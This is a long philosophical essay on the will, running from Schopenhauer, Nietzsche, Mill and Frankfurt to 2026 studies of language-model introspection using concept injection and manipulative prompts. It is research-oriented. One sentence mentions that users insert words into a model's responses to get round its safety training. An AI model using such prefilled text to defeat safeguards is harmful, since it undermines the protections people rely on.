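Benham, in *Analogies and Other Minds*, replies that this misunderstands how analogies work, and that they can be particularly suitable for drawing conclusions from a single instance. Suppose a jeweller opens one of a hundred watches from the same production line and finds a battery. Although she has opened only one, she can reasonably expect to find batteries in the other ninety-nine, because she knows how factories make watches. She wouldn't expect to find one in a sundial, because the fact that it also tells the time gives her no reason to think it is like the watch inside.

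Schopenhauer doesn't have such a reason. The likenesses he mentions, filling space and having effects, are common to all objects. His body is also unusual, since most objects aren't alive.

His best answer is that he is arguing by elimination rather than generalising, since stones must have some inner nature and will is the only one he can think of. But what he can think of depends on what he has experienced. A child who has only ever drunk milk might be unable to imagine anything else in a sealed bottle, even though it could be full of vinegar.

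### Similar behaviour with different causes

Things that behave alike may work differently inside. Two clocks can show the same time even though a falling weight drives one and a battery drives the other. Schopenhauer himself says that we can reason from an effect to a cause, but "not to a similar cause".

Schopenhauer can reply that he doesn't regard will as a hidden cause of movement, so he doesn't need to show that stones and people have similar mechanisms. He cites the physiologist Reil, who compared the contraction of a muscle to that of a wet cord. Even if Reil could explain the muscle completely this way, he says, it would still be certain that a voluntary movement is an act of will. In the same way, a complete physics of falling stones would not affect his claim about their inner nature.

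If so, how stones and rivers behave is no evidence for Schopenhauer's claim either. Yet in section 23 he writes that water hurries to the ocean, iron flies readily to the magnet, and electric poles are eager to reunite. He thinks that anyone who observes this will easily recognise their own nature in it. Much of the likeness comes from words like "hurries" and "eager", and it mostly disappears if one says that water runs downhill.

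### Telling a decision from a fall

If everything has a will, it may seem that the word no longer distinguishes someone who decides to jump off a wall from someone who falls off it. Schopenhauer answers that the same will appears in different grades, as both the first light of dawn and the light of noon are sunlight. He tells the grades apart by what sets a change off:

| What sets the change off | How it works | Examples |
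|---|---|---|
| Cause, in the narrow sense | It undergoes as much change as it produces, and a larger cause has a proportionally larger effect | Collisions, chemical changes |
| Stimulus | Its effect is out of proportion to it, so slightly more of it may have a much larger effect or cancel the earlier one | Growth, digestion, a pupil shrinking in bright light |
| Motive | It works through what the agent perceives or thinks | The actions of animals and people |

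He allows for borderline cases such as breathing, which might fall between stimulus and motive. He finally counts it as an effect of motives because people can hold their breath if they have a reason to.

Instinct is important to Schopenhauer's argument because he thinks it shows that there can be will without knowledge of an end. A one-year-old bird builds a nest for eggs it has no idea of. The larva of a male stag beetle, he says, makes a hole for its metamorphosis that is twice as large as a female's, to leave room for horns it knows nothing about. If an animal can will without knowing what its action is for, he argues, then so can a plant, and finally a stone. Biologists now explain the larger hole by natural selection. Larvae that made roomier holes would have been more likely to survive and breed, so the habit could spread even if no larva was striving to make room for its horns.

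Schopenhauer's grades answer the objection as it stands. Jumping off the wall involves a motive and falling off it doesn't, so he can distinguish the two as well as anyone. But "motive" now marks the distinction that "will" used to mark. Suppose a vet wants to know whether a dog decided to stop at the kerb. Telling her that the dog has a will doesn't help, since on this view the kerb has one too. She needs to know whether the dog acted on a motive, and she would have to find that out with experiments like those on rats.

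The grades are also harder to apply to machines. The tiny drop in temperature that triggers a thermostat fits the description of a stimulus quite well, because it can start a large boiler. Schopenhauer reserves stimuli for living things, but his definition doesn't mention life.

### Nietzsche on the parts of willing

Friedrich Nietzsche thought that the trouble began earlier, with the claim that people know what their own willing is. In *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), he accuses Schopenhauer of taking over a popular prejudice and exaggerating it. Willing, he says, is complicated, and is "a unity only in name". In section 19 he finds several things in it:

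- sensations of the state we are leaving, of the state we are moving towards, and of the movement between them
- a feeling in the muscles, which starts from habit even if we keep our arms and legs still
- a thought that directs the rest
- an emotion of command, which includes the certainty that something in us will obey

On Nietzsche's account, a person who wills both gives the order and carries it out, but the word "I" hides this. Because she usually wills something only when she can expect her body to obey, she comes to believe that willing is enough to produce the action, and she credits her will with what the parts of her that obeyed did. This would help explain why willing and moving seemed to Schopenhauer to be one event.

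Nietzsche also denies, in section 16, that "I will" is an immediate certainty. To recognise a present state as willing, rather than as feeling or thinking, a person has to compare it with states she already knows. So even the second step of Schopenhauer's argument depends on interpretation. Peter Carruthers reached a similar conclusion about how people know their own decisions.

Schopenhauer asks readers to separate the innermost part of willing from its human form and transfer only that part to other things. He could therefore reply that everything on the list belongs to the human form, and that striving remains when we take it away. Nietzsche rejects this, at least for the directing thought. He says we shouldn't imagine that we could remove the thought and still have the will left over.

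A hungry baby who doesn't yet know that milk would help is restless, and something in her seems to press for a change, although she has no thought of what she wants. So Schopenhauer may be right that some part of willing can remain without that thought. But most people would call it an urge and not a will, since the baby hasn't settled on anything. As Schopenhauer removes more from willing to make it fit a stone, he has less reason to call what remains "will".

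Nietzsche was not very cautious with the word himself. In the same chapter he says that life itself is "will to power", and he imagines someone finding a will to power throughout nature, though he grants that this too would be only an interpretation.

### Mill's argument about other people

In an 1865 book about Sir William Hamilton, John Stuart Mill used his own case to reach a much more modest conclusion, that other people have minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds*, Mill gives two grounds. Other people have bodies like his, and he knows that in his own case feelings depend on having such a body. They also act in the ways that his own feelings cause him to act.

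Mill describes a chain with three links in his own case: something affects his body, he has a feeling, and he behaves in a certain way. In other people he can observe only the first and last links, but they go together as regularly as they do in him, so he infers that the middle link is there too. He compares this to Newton's reasoning that the force that makes an apple fall also keeps the planets in their orbits. Newton had to show only that nobody needed to suppose another force, not that no other force could do it.

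The same argument applies to the will. A man sees rain, decides to take an umbrella, and takes it. When he sees his neighbour look out at the rain and come back with her umbrella, he infers that she decided to take it. Unlike Schopenhauer, he relies on a detailed likeness, and he can make further predictions from it. If she has decided to stay dry, she will probably also put on her boots, and he can watch whether she does.

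He cannot check the decision itself. Some philosophers have thought that this ruins the argument, because nobody can observe another person's mind, even in principle. A. J. Ayer pointed out that telepathy wouldn't help, since a telepath who had someone else's experience would only be having one of his own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alec Hyslop and Frank Jackson answer that it isn't obvious why being unable to check the conclusion matters. They add that if nobody can verify it, nobody can refute it either.

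Mill's chain has another weakness. He says he knows that in his own case the first link could not produce the last without a feeling in between, but this is doubtful for decisions. James's sleeper gets up without noticing any decision, and many people pick up an umbrella without thinking about it. So a person who looked carefully at her own case would conclude that her neighbour sometimes decides and sometimes doesn't.

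### Why the argument weakens with distance

Hyslop improves on Mill's argument by reasoning from causes to effects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warns against assuming that similar effects have similar causes, since another person's behaviour might have purely physical causes. It is safer to assume that similar causes have similar effects. States of my body cause my mental states, so similar states in another person's body should cause similar mental states in her.

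This version is strong for other human beings, whose brains are much like one's own, and it still has some force for chimpanzees. It gives less support for a will in crows, and less again in cuttlefish, whose last common ancestor with people lived more than 500 million years ago. The analogy gives us little reason to think that a cuttlefish has a will, but its unfamiliar kind of brain isn't evidence that it has none, because different causes may still have similar effects.

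How a speaker learned the words matters too. A child learns to say "I've made up my mind" while making choices of her own, and adults correct her if she says it and then keeps wavering. A parrot can learn the same words by hearing people say them. Both may say them at a suitable moment, but copying alone could explain the parrot's words, as it could those of a machine built to imitate people.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of the speakers who have made a decision would say these words at a certain moment, and so would 10% of those who haven't. Hearing the words then multiplies the odds that the speaker has decided by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If copying would lead 80% of the undecided speakers to say them too, hearing them multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so the same words provide almost no evidence of a decision.

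Some philosophers prefer to argue that other people's minds are the best explanation of what they do, as List argues for agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Robert Pargetter favours this approach partly because it can apply to species that behave, think or feel differently from people. Suppose an octopus is trying to open a jar of food and ignores a crab that it would normally chase. A researcher might explain this by supposing that the octopus has settled on the jar. She can test this by emptying the jar while the octopus watches, to see whether it goes after the crab. Her own experience of sticking to a choice may have given her the idea, but her evidence for it would be the octopus's behaviour.

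Andrew Melnyk objects that outward behaviour can show that something has a mind only if we also draw on what we know from our own case. Whether this applies to the will depends on how we define it. If having a will means settling on an action and sticking to it, the researcher can learn a good deal from how the octopus behaves with the jar and the crab. If willing also has to feel like something, she still has to ask how similar the octopus is to her, and one difference is that most of its neurons are in its arms.

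## Can an AI system's reports about its intentions reveal a will?

Unlike an octopus, a chatbot can write "I intended that", but copying alone could explain the words, as it could for a parrot that says "I've made up my mind". Researchers have tried to address this problem by changing what goes on inside a model and checking whether its answers about itself change too.

### Why the words are weak evidence

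A language model learns from text in which people often write about their own minds, such as novels and diaries that describe saying something on purpose or blurting it out by accident. The model could learn from this text when an English speaker would say "I meant to", whether or not it had any intentions. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, warns that this training shows models how to sound introspective even if they aren't.

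Developers then train the model further on how to answer questions, including questions about itself. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic compared versions of the company's Claude models that shared the same original network but had different further training. He asked each version whether it detected a thought planted in it. When nobody had planted one, the public versions almost never claimed to find one, while some versions trained to avoid refusing requests often did. Their further training had evidently changed how readily they made such claims.

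Even a true report may not come from introspection. A language model can correctly report that it is a transformer, the usual type of network for such models, because its developers trained it to give that answer. A person can likewise report that she has a liver without having felt it.

### Four criteria for a report

Lindsey counts a model's description of its own internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria:

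- **Accuracy.** The description is true.
- **Grounding.** The description depends causally on the state, so a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality.** This influence stays inside the model and doesn't pass through text the model has already written. If a model rereads its answers, notices that they keep mentioning bread, and concludes that it is preoccupied with bread, it has done only what any reader could do.
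- **Metacognitive representation.** Something in the model registers the fact about its state before or during the report, so the report isn't just the state turning into words.

The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers stimulate a model in a way that makes it likely to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation makes it finish with "love". The sentence is true and depends on the state, but the model did not register a thought about love before it produced the word. Lindsey therefore asks questions that take a further step to answer, such as whether the model notices an unexpected thought. He accepts that the answers are only indirect evidence.

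### A word the model did not choose

As a language model reads a text, its network turns each word or part of a word into long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey asked the model to talk about bread, recorded its activations just before it answered, and subtracted the average for other words. Concept injection adds such a pattern to the model's activity while it is doing something else:

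*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original activity at one layer, *v* is the pattern, and *α* sets how strongly the researcher injects it.

In the experiment closest to willing, Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He then filled in the answer himself with a random word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, and asked whether the model had meant to say that word or had said it by accident. Models typically answered, correctly, that it was an accident.

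He then injected the pattern for "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, before the word appeared in its answer. The model was then less likely to call the word an accident. It sometimes said it had meant the word and made up a reason for thinking of bread. One reason was so strange that the model then took it back. People who defended a photograph they hadn't chosen also invented reasons, although nobody had changed anything inside them.

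Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting the pattern for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the match between the pattern and the word mattered. He also checked that the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had garbled what it read. The effect was largest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, and many of the others showed a smaller effect.

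When Lindsey instead injected the pattern after "bread" had appeared, while he was asking about it, the model became no more likely to accept the word. Its answer therefore seems to depend on what was going on inside it before the word appeared, and the earlier injection didn't work simply by making the model favour bread when it answered. Lindsey suggests that the model checks the word against its earlier prediction of what it would say. Such a check could be useful because users sometimes insert words into a model's responses to get round its safety training.

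When the model accepts "bread" after an injection, its answer is at least partly false, because Lindsey supplied the word. The error is informative because it shows that what the model says about its intentions can depend on its earlier activity. This is evidence that the model's reports are grounded, though not that they are accurate. Similarly, if holding a match near a thermostat makes it register the wrong room temperature, the error shows that the thermostat responds to its sensor.

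It is less clear that the injected pattern is an intention to say "bread". It might instead lead the model to treat the sentence as related to bread, so that "bread" seems a reasonable answer. Being able to copy the sentence doesn't rule this out, since a person can copy "The cat slept on the stairs" perfectly while thinking about lunch. But Lindsey took the patterns from moments when the model was about to talk about the word, so they may include something like a plan to say it.

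In another experiment, Lindsey injected patterns while models read similar sentences, and asked them to name the word they were thinking about. In Claude Opus 4.1, this worked best about two thirds of the way through the network. Injecting a pattern there did not make the model accept a word it had disowned. That worked best slightly past the halfway point. So the state that leads a model to say "I'm thinking about bread" may differ from the one that leads it to say "I meant to say bread". Lindsey concludes that models use several mechanisms, each for a different kind of report.

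### Detecting a planted thought

In his best-known test, Lindsey told a model that he could inject thoughts into its network and would do so on some trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before naming the concept, and then name it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of the trials with an injection at the best layer and strength. The public Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

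A correct detection is therefore fairly good evidence of an injection. Even if the true false alarm rate were 3%, about the highest plausible rate given no false alarms in 100 trials, a correct detection would multiply the odds of an injection by 0.20/0.03, or about 7. A denial would be much weaker evidence that there was no injection. If all the failures were denials, a denial would multiply the odds of an injection by about 0.8.

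The failures were often odd. After an injection of "ocean", the model reported detecting nothing and then remarked that the ocean was calm. On another trial, it wrote that its mental state felt like its typical "amphitheaters", stopped, and reported an injected thought about amphitheatres. When Lindsey made the injection too strong, the model could write only about the concept instead of answering the question, or produce gibberish.

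Lindsey tested several simple explanations of the model's successes. The injections might have made the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, but they didn't increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no". Or the model might have claimed to detect a thought so that it could talk about the injected concept. When he let it talk about any concept if it detected nothing, it still detected 18% of 50 injections.

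The wording of the question mattered a lot, though. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the rate of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. The test may therefore show what a model can do when someone tells it what to look for, but little about how it usually describes itself.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

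Lindsey also tested whether models can control their internal states. He told them to copy out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He then measured how closely their internal activity matched the pattern for that word.

In every model, the match was closer when the model was told to think about the word. Most models still showed some trace of the word when told not to think about it. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, so it had little effect on what the model wrote.

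This looks a little like willing, because the model carries out an instruction inwardly while doing something else, but a simpler process may be enough to explain it. The instruction may mark "aquariums" as worth attending to, so the model keeps picking the word up from the prompt as it writes. Lindsey suggests something like this and says the ability may not require introspective awareness. The model also never has to choose between aquariums and something else, or keep thinking about them when it has a reason to stop. The experiment is better evidence that a model can follow an instruction about its own activity than that it has settled on anything.

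### Noticing something odd

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning the model's report must depend on internal states beyond what the input alone reveals. The second is second-order computation, meaning some part of the model must represent the model's other states as its own. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number rose above a threshold could be very reliable without meeting the second condition. Carruthers made a similar point about monkeys that skip trials.

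Singh and colleagues showed that a test can easily fail the first condition. In an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, models were given prompts containing false claims and had to predict, from examples, how strongly their own activity favoured the true or the false answer. Singh and colleagues gave a simple classifier only a pair of names for each question, such as "France" and "Rome", with no sign that anything was false. The classifier matched or beat the models. On one measure, Gemma 3 27B chose the right category out of three 48% of the time, while the classifier did so 57% of the time. The models may therefore have been guessing from the names instead of reading their own states.

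Lindsey's injections avoid this problem because they leave the text unchanged. Singh and colleagues accept this, but point out that his trials contain either an injection or nothing unusual, so "someone changed my activations" is true on exactly the same trials as "something odd is happening". They therefore added a third kind of trial, called "gaslight", in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a certain word and must relate everything to it, but nobody changes its activations. They used open models because people outside Anthropic cannot inspect Claude's internal activity.

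Several models mistook the prompt for an injection. When Gemma 3 27B could answer only whether or not there was an injection, it reported one in 10.9% of trials with a real injection and 48.5% of trials with only a prompt. It never reported one when the researchers had done nothing.

They then allowed "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

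| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Used only a prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

The model answered "prompt manipulation" more often after an injection than after a manipulative prompt. This supports the view that it could detect an anomaly but not identify what kind. Its answers were still somewhat informative, because when it reported some kind of interference, it chose "injection" 52% of the time after an injection, compared with 38% after a manipulative prompt. The results also varied widely between concepts.

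This may not apply to Claude. In the researchers' main tests, injections into Llama 3.1 70B worked best at layer 2, near the start of the network, while Lindsey's injections into Claude Opus 4.1 worked best about two thirds of the way through. Activity that early may still be close to the words of the prompt, which could make the two kinds of interference harder to tell apart.

A model that cannot tell an injection from a prompt may still be able to introspect. Someone may know that she is thinking about bread without knowing whether a smell or an advertisement started the thought. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor the content of its states without knowing where they came from. They conclude that success on Lindsey's test does not establish introspection, but they don't claim that models lack it.

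### Does the criticism reach the disowned word?

Singh and colleagues didn't examine the experiment in which a model disowns a word, and their prompt-only result doesn't carry over to it directly. In that experiment, injecting a pattern that matched the word "bread" made the model more willing to accept the word as its own, but injecting an unrelated pattern did not. If the model could detect only that something was odd, it could not distinguish between the two patterns. Neither injection would give it a reason to accept the word, and either might even make it more likely to call the word an accident.

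Researchers could also run this experiment using only a prompt, by telling a model that it is obsessed with bread, inserting "bread" into its response, and asking whether it meant to say that. It would probably say yes. In the injected-thought test, reporting an injection after such a prompt is a mistake, because the question is about where the thought came from. Here the answer might be partly right, because the prompt could have led the model to be about to say "bread". An intention can have an outside cause, as when a shopper intends to buy bread because of an advertisement.

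But the model might also answer yes just because there is so much talk of bread in the conversation. To test this, researchers could leave the prompt unchanged and remove the bread pattern from the model's earlier activity. If the model then answered no, its answer would depend on that activity. If it still answered yes, it could be relying on the text.

The condition of second-order computation applies to the disowned word. A model could compare "bread" with its earlier prediction and answer "accident" when they don't match, without representing the prediction as its own intention. The mechanism Lindsey proposes might be only a comparison like this. So his experiment is good evidence that a model's answer can depend on an earlier internal state, but weak evidence that the model represents this state as an intention.

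### Could an outsider do as well?

Siyuan Song and colleagues proposed a stricter test of privileged access in 2025. According to Lindsey, they count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about an AI system's internal states than an outsider without special knowledge could get with the same amount of computation or less.

The disowned word probably doesn't meet this standard. When Lindsey injected nothing, a reader of the conversation would probably have guessed that "bread" was an accident, since it had nothing to do with the sentence. When he injected the pattern, the reader would have made the same guess and been right that the model hadn't chosen the word. The model's answer drew on something the reader couldn't see, but this made it less accurate about where the word came from. A better test would mix surprising words that the model chose with equally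 surprising words that researchers inserted into its response, and check whether the model could sort them better than a reader.

The injected-thought test does better. An outsider who sees the same text on every trial can only guess, and would be right half the time if half the trials had injections. A model that detected 20% of those injections and never gave a false alarm would be right 60% of the time. The advantage is small, but the outsider could not match it by reading the text more carefully.

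*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models predict their own behaviour and each other's. Without first reasoning step by step, the models had to, for example, predict a particular word in an answer before writing it, or identify which of several similar questions had led to one of their answers. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (*p* = 0.0210).

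This result is about what models do, so it doesn't show that they can report their internal states. A model might work out its answer internally and base its prediction on that answer. In earlier tests, Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than expected from this similarity.

One task was closer to willing. Models faced ethical dilemmas and had to predict which action they would choose after reasoning at length. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its later choices better than its immediate answers did. Naphade and colleagues take this to mean that the model can access its later decision without working through the reasoning.

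Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests a different explanation. Asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the prompt, which they suggest led it to consider the dilemma more carefully. If so, it predicted its choice by thinking about the dilemma rather than by observing itself, much as the woman asked "tea or coffee?" answers by making up her mind. The result might then provide evidence about how the model decides, but little about introspection.

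### What happens inside when a model reports a change

Singh and colleagues asked for evidence about how models produce their reports, and *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides some. The researchers gave three small open models a list of ten words and either injected a concept at one of the words or did nothing. The model had to answer with the label of the affected word or "none". The researchers looked only at the first piece of the answer, so the model could not get clues from what it had already written.

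Averaged over six ways of labelling the words, the three models picked the right word after 44% to 66% of injections, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten words. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of the trials without an injection. But this depended heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in a shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B gave a false alarm on about 87% of those trials.

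Zou and colleagues traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, which are parts of the network that carry information from one position in the text to another. The gate heads affect whether the model reports a change, and the router heads help select the word it names. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one word with router activity from an injection at another, the models named the router's word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word on 3% to 5%. Restoring the gate heads' normal activity made the models answer "none" more often, even when the router heads still carried the location.

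The researchers see this as support for Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the model doesn't turn information about the injection straight into an answer. That seems right, but having two stages is compatible with second-order computation without establishing it. A fire alarm panel can also have one circuit that sounds the bell and another that lights up the room number, and nobody thinks the panel represents its own states as its own.

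Zou and colleagues also tested whether models merely notice something odd by injecting random patterns of the same size as the concept patterns. Two of the models found the affected word less than 1% of the time and the third about 7% of the time, and none reported changes more often than when nothing was injected. So the models do not respond to every large disturbance.

The comparison isn't quite fair, however, because the researchers chose the 300 concepts that the models had located best in earlier trials but didn't select the random patterns in this way. The comparison also leaves open whether the models respond to any *meaningful* disturbance, including one from a prompt. And detecting an injection at the sixth word on a list is very different from knowing what one intends.

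### Preferences a model acts on before it can report them

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, studied something closer to the reasons for a choice. They trained models to choose on behalf of 100 fictional characters, each with hidden preferences. Gregor Samsa, for example, might care about a washing machine's noise and price. For each character, the researchers drew up five weights between −100 and 100 and scored each option as

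*U*(*x*) = Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub>*s*<sub>*i*</sub>

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight on a feature and *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is where the option falls between the lowest and highest possible values of that feature.

In an invented example with only two features, suppose a character gives room size a weight of 100 and noise a weight of −50. A hotel with scores of 0.6 for size and 0.8 for noise gets 60 − 40, or 20. A second hotel, with scores of 0.5 and 0.2, gets 50 − 10, or 40, so the model should choose it.

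The training examples showed only the right choices and never mentioned the weights. The researchers then used a model's new choices to work out which weights it was using. They asked it to report its weights in separate conversations, so that it could not look back at its choices.

Early in training, the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights. Two smaller models also became good at choosing, but their reports became negatively correlated with the weights they were using.

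The researchers think a model can report its preferences accurately when training stores them early enough in the network for the parts that produce reports to use them. In support of this, a 14-billion-parameter model reported its preference weights much better when they trained only its first 10, 15 or 20 layers than when they also trained later ones.

They also looked for signs of grounding that didn't depend on the reports being true. In 32 models that reported accurately and 32 that didn't, they compared the parts of each model that contributed to its choices with the parts that contributed to its reports. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others, where 1 is a perfect match. This suggests that the accurate reports more often shared a cause with the choices. But the two groups overlapped, so the method cannot yet show whether a particular model's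 report is grounded.

Researchers had trained the preferences of fictional characters into the model, so it would be a stretch to call those preferences the model's own will. Still, the early stage of training shows that something inside a model can systematically guide its choices while the model's reports about it are mostly wrong.

### From a report to a state, and from a state to a will

Two steps are needed to infer that an AI system has a will from its report "I intended that". We must first infer that the system has the internal state it describes, and then that having this state means it has a will. Experiments on introspection are mainly relevant to the first step.

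The model's answer about the disowned word depends on its activity before the word appeared, but the model may not represent that activity as an intention. Even if later experiments remove this doubt and show that a model reliably reports what it was about to say, its reports may not reveal a will. Lindsey uses "intentions", in quotation marks, for the model's earlier predictions of its own next words, and whether such a prediction is an act of willing depends on what we mean by the will.

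On Hobbes's definition, a system's leaning towards a word might be a will, if we can call the leaning an appetite and it leads directly to the word. Bratman would probably require more, since a leaning towards one word need not end any deliberation or guide later plans. List would ask whether the system has beliefs and goals that make the difference to what it does. If willing has to feel like something, as Hume thought, even a report that met all of Lindsey's criteria would not settle whether the system has a will. Lindsey says his experiments don't address whether models have subjective experience.

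Better introspection would not settle which of these definitions to use. A nurse with a thermometer accurate to a thousandth of a degree still needs a definition of fever. Even if a model could report every number in its network without error, we would still have to decide what a state has to do to count as an intention. Asking the model whether the state is its will doesn't help either, because the model learned the word "will" from people who disagree about what it means.

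A failure to introspect would not show that a model has no will, either. The rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food gives no report, and the early model in the study of hidden preferences chose consistently but described its preferences badly. Definitions based on settling on a course of action and carrying it out do not require the agent to know that it has settled.

Frankfurt's account is a partial exception, because an agent that wants a particular desire to move it must represent that desire in some way. But it might do this without being able to put the desire into words. Lindsey similarly points out that people who cannot speak or write can presumably still introspect.

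To support the second step, researchers would have to study what the state does over time. Suppose a language-model agent has to arrange a trip and chooses the train over the plane. Researchers could look for an internal state that forms when it chooses, change that state, and see whether the agent stops looking for hotels near the station. They could also show the agent an advertisement for a flight no better than those it has already rejected, and see whether it sticks with the train. If it stuck with the train because of that state, this would be evidence of an intention in Bratman's sense, even if nobody had asked the agent anything. Researchers could then ask the agent which way it had decided to travel and compare its answer with the state they had found.

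## Must a definition of the will treat humans as special?

Researchers who look for an intention inside a travel-booking agent are looking for something that people first noticed in themselves. It is a short step from there to thinking that only people have it. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Any definition of the will must count ordinary human decisions as willing.
- The human case is the one people know best.
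- Only human beings have wills.

A definition of the will has to cover ordinary human decisions, such as deciding to get up or picking tea over coffee. People also know human deciding better than any other kind, even if they know less about it than they tend to think. But it doesn't follow that only humans have wills. Any definition of "star" has to include the Sun, the star astronomers know best, but there are billions of others. Someone who had studied only the Sun might have thought that a star must be bright enough to read by, when the Sun looks so bright only because it is close.

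It could still turn out that only people have wills, but we would have to learn that by studying crows and computers. A definition that excluded them in advance would settle the question without any study.

Philosophers who think the human will is special usually name a feature that sets it apart. Aquinas and Kant named reason, but a newborn baby can't yet use reason to act on a principle. If babies or people with severe cognitive impairments lack a feature, it can't be what separates all human beings from everything else. We also need to ask whether anything besides humans has the feature, and whether it is part of willing or of something that often goes with willing, such as responsibility.

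### Wanting a desire to win

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) allowed that other animals have desires and make choices, and that some even appear to deliberate. But it seemed to him that only people also have desires about their desires. He called a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have a certain desire a second-order desire. He defined an agent's will as the first-order desire that moves her all the way to action, or would move her if she acted. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular desire to be one's will.

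To understand his patients better, a doctor who treats drug addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug without wanting the craving to make him take it. He has a second-order desire but no second-order volition. A man has both if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work, rather than his other desires, to determine what he does.

Frankfurt's best-known example is of two addicts with the same irresistible craving. One hates his craving. He wants to take the drug and also wants not to, and he wants to act on the desire not to take it. The other addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. Frankfurt calls him a wanton. A wanton can reason well about how to get the drug, but he never considers whether he wants to be the sort of agent his desires make him. Frankfurt thought that every non-human animal with desires is a wanton, and so are all very young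 children and perhaps some adults.

A baby who grabs a rattle because she wants it has a will in Frankfurt's sense, and so does a dog that swims after meat. Both are wantons, but Frankfurt wrote that a wanton "does not care about his will", so a wanton must have one. They lack second-order volitions, which he thought necessary for being a person and for having a *free* will. ("Person" is a technical term here, and calling a baby a wanton doesn't settle how anyone should treat her.) He also thought it possible in principle for members of other species to be persons, and for some human beings not to be.

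Frankfurt's definition of the will is close to Hobbes's definition of it as the last appetite, and it also leaves out settling on a course of action. Frankfurt accepted that someone may have a settled intention to do one thing and still do another because a conflicting desire is stronger. On his definition, the person's will is then the stronger desire, not the intention.

If the definition of the will required second-order volitions, wantons would not have a will. Suppose a man with advanced dementia pushes away his soup, points at the pudding, and keeps pointing when a nurse offers the soup again. He may have no view about which of his desires should move him, but he has settled on the pudding. It is hard to say what he is doing if he has no will. Healthy adults also sometimes act without second-order volitions, as Frankfurt noted. Most people who want tea, for example, have no view about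 whether that desire should move them.

The man and the baby belong to a species whose members normally form second-order volitions, but that doesn't give them the ability to do so, just as a baby can't read even though human beings can normally learn to. Belonging to the species may still be a good reason to treat them as we treat other people.

The claim that only people have second-order volitions is also less certain than Frankfurt thought. He observed that no other animal appears to have them, but gave no experimental evidence. On his account, a person can want something without feeling anything at the prospect of it or being aware of wanting it. A machine that represented its own goals and favoured one of them as the goal to act on might therefore meet his condition without being conscious.

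A Pomona College course summary of Frankfurt's paper raises the question of why we should stop at the second order. An addict might want to abstain, want that desire to win, and also wish he didn't care so much which desire wins. Frankfurt answered that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a desire, which means deciding that no further question about it remains. This seems right, but it makes deciding more basic than second-order volition. If people must be able to settle a question before their higher-order desires can settle anything, then a creature with a will may form second-order volitions but doesn't need them to have a will. Second-order volitions still help explain how people govern themselves and why an addict can feel defeated by his own desire.

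### Feeling, and what people say about robots

Conscious experience doesn't separate human beings from other animals unless dogs and monkeys feel nothing, which few people now believe. Babies also have conscious experience without a fully developed capacity to will. Theriault and Young (2014), in *Taking an "Intentional Stance" on Moral Psychology*, point out that people readily attribute sensations to a baby but recognise that she has a limited ability to form intentions and act on them. They treat these capacities as two dimensions, Experience and Agency, along which people judge minds.

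Babies can feel but don't have a will, so feeling isn't enough for a will. Whether something could will without feeling depends on whether willing is more like heat, which can exist without being felt, or like pain, which can't. Some philosophers look to ordinary usage for help with such questions.

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, asked 179 adults to imagine a humanoid machine called Sal, which looks, talks and acts just like a person. Some read that machines like Sal actually feel pain, experience emotions and consciously deliberate. Others read that they do none of these things. Sal then notices that a man has left his wallet in a coffee shop, and either returns it or steals it. On a scale from 1 to 6, people's average agreement that Sal acted of his own free will was 4.98 if Sal was conscious and 2.97 if not. (The paper describes 6 as strong disagreement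 for this experiment, but its conclusions make sense only if 6 meant strong agreement.) It made no difference whether Sal returned the wallet or stole it. Agreement that Sal *decided* to take or return the wallet, which matters more for defining the will, followed the same pattern.

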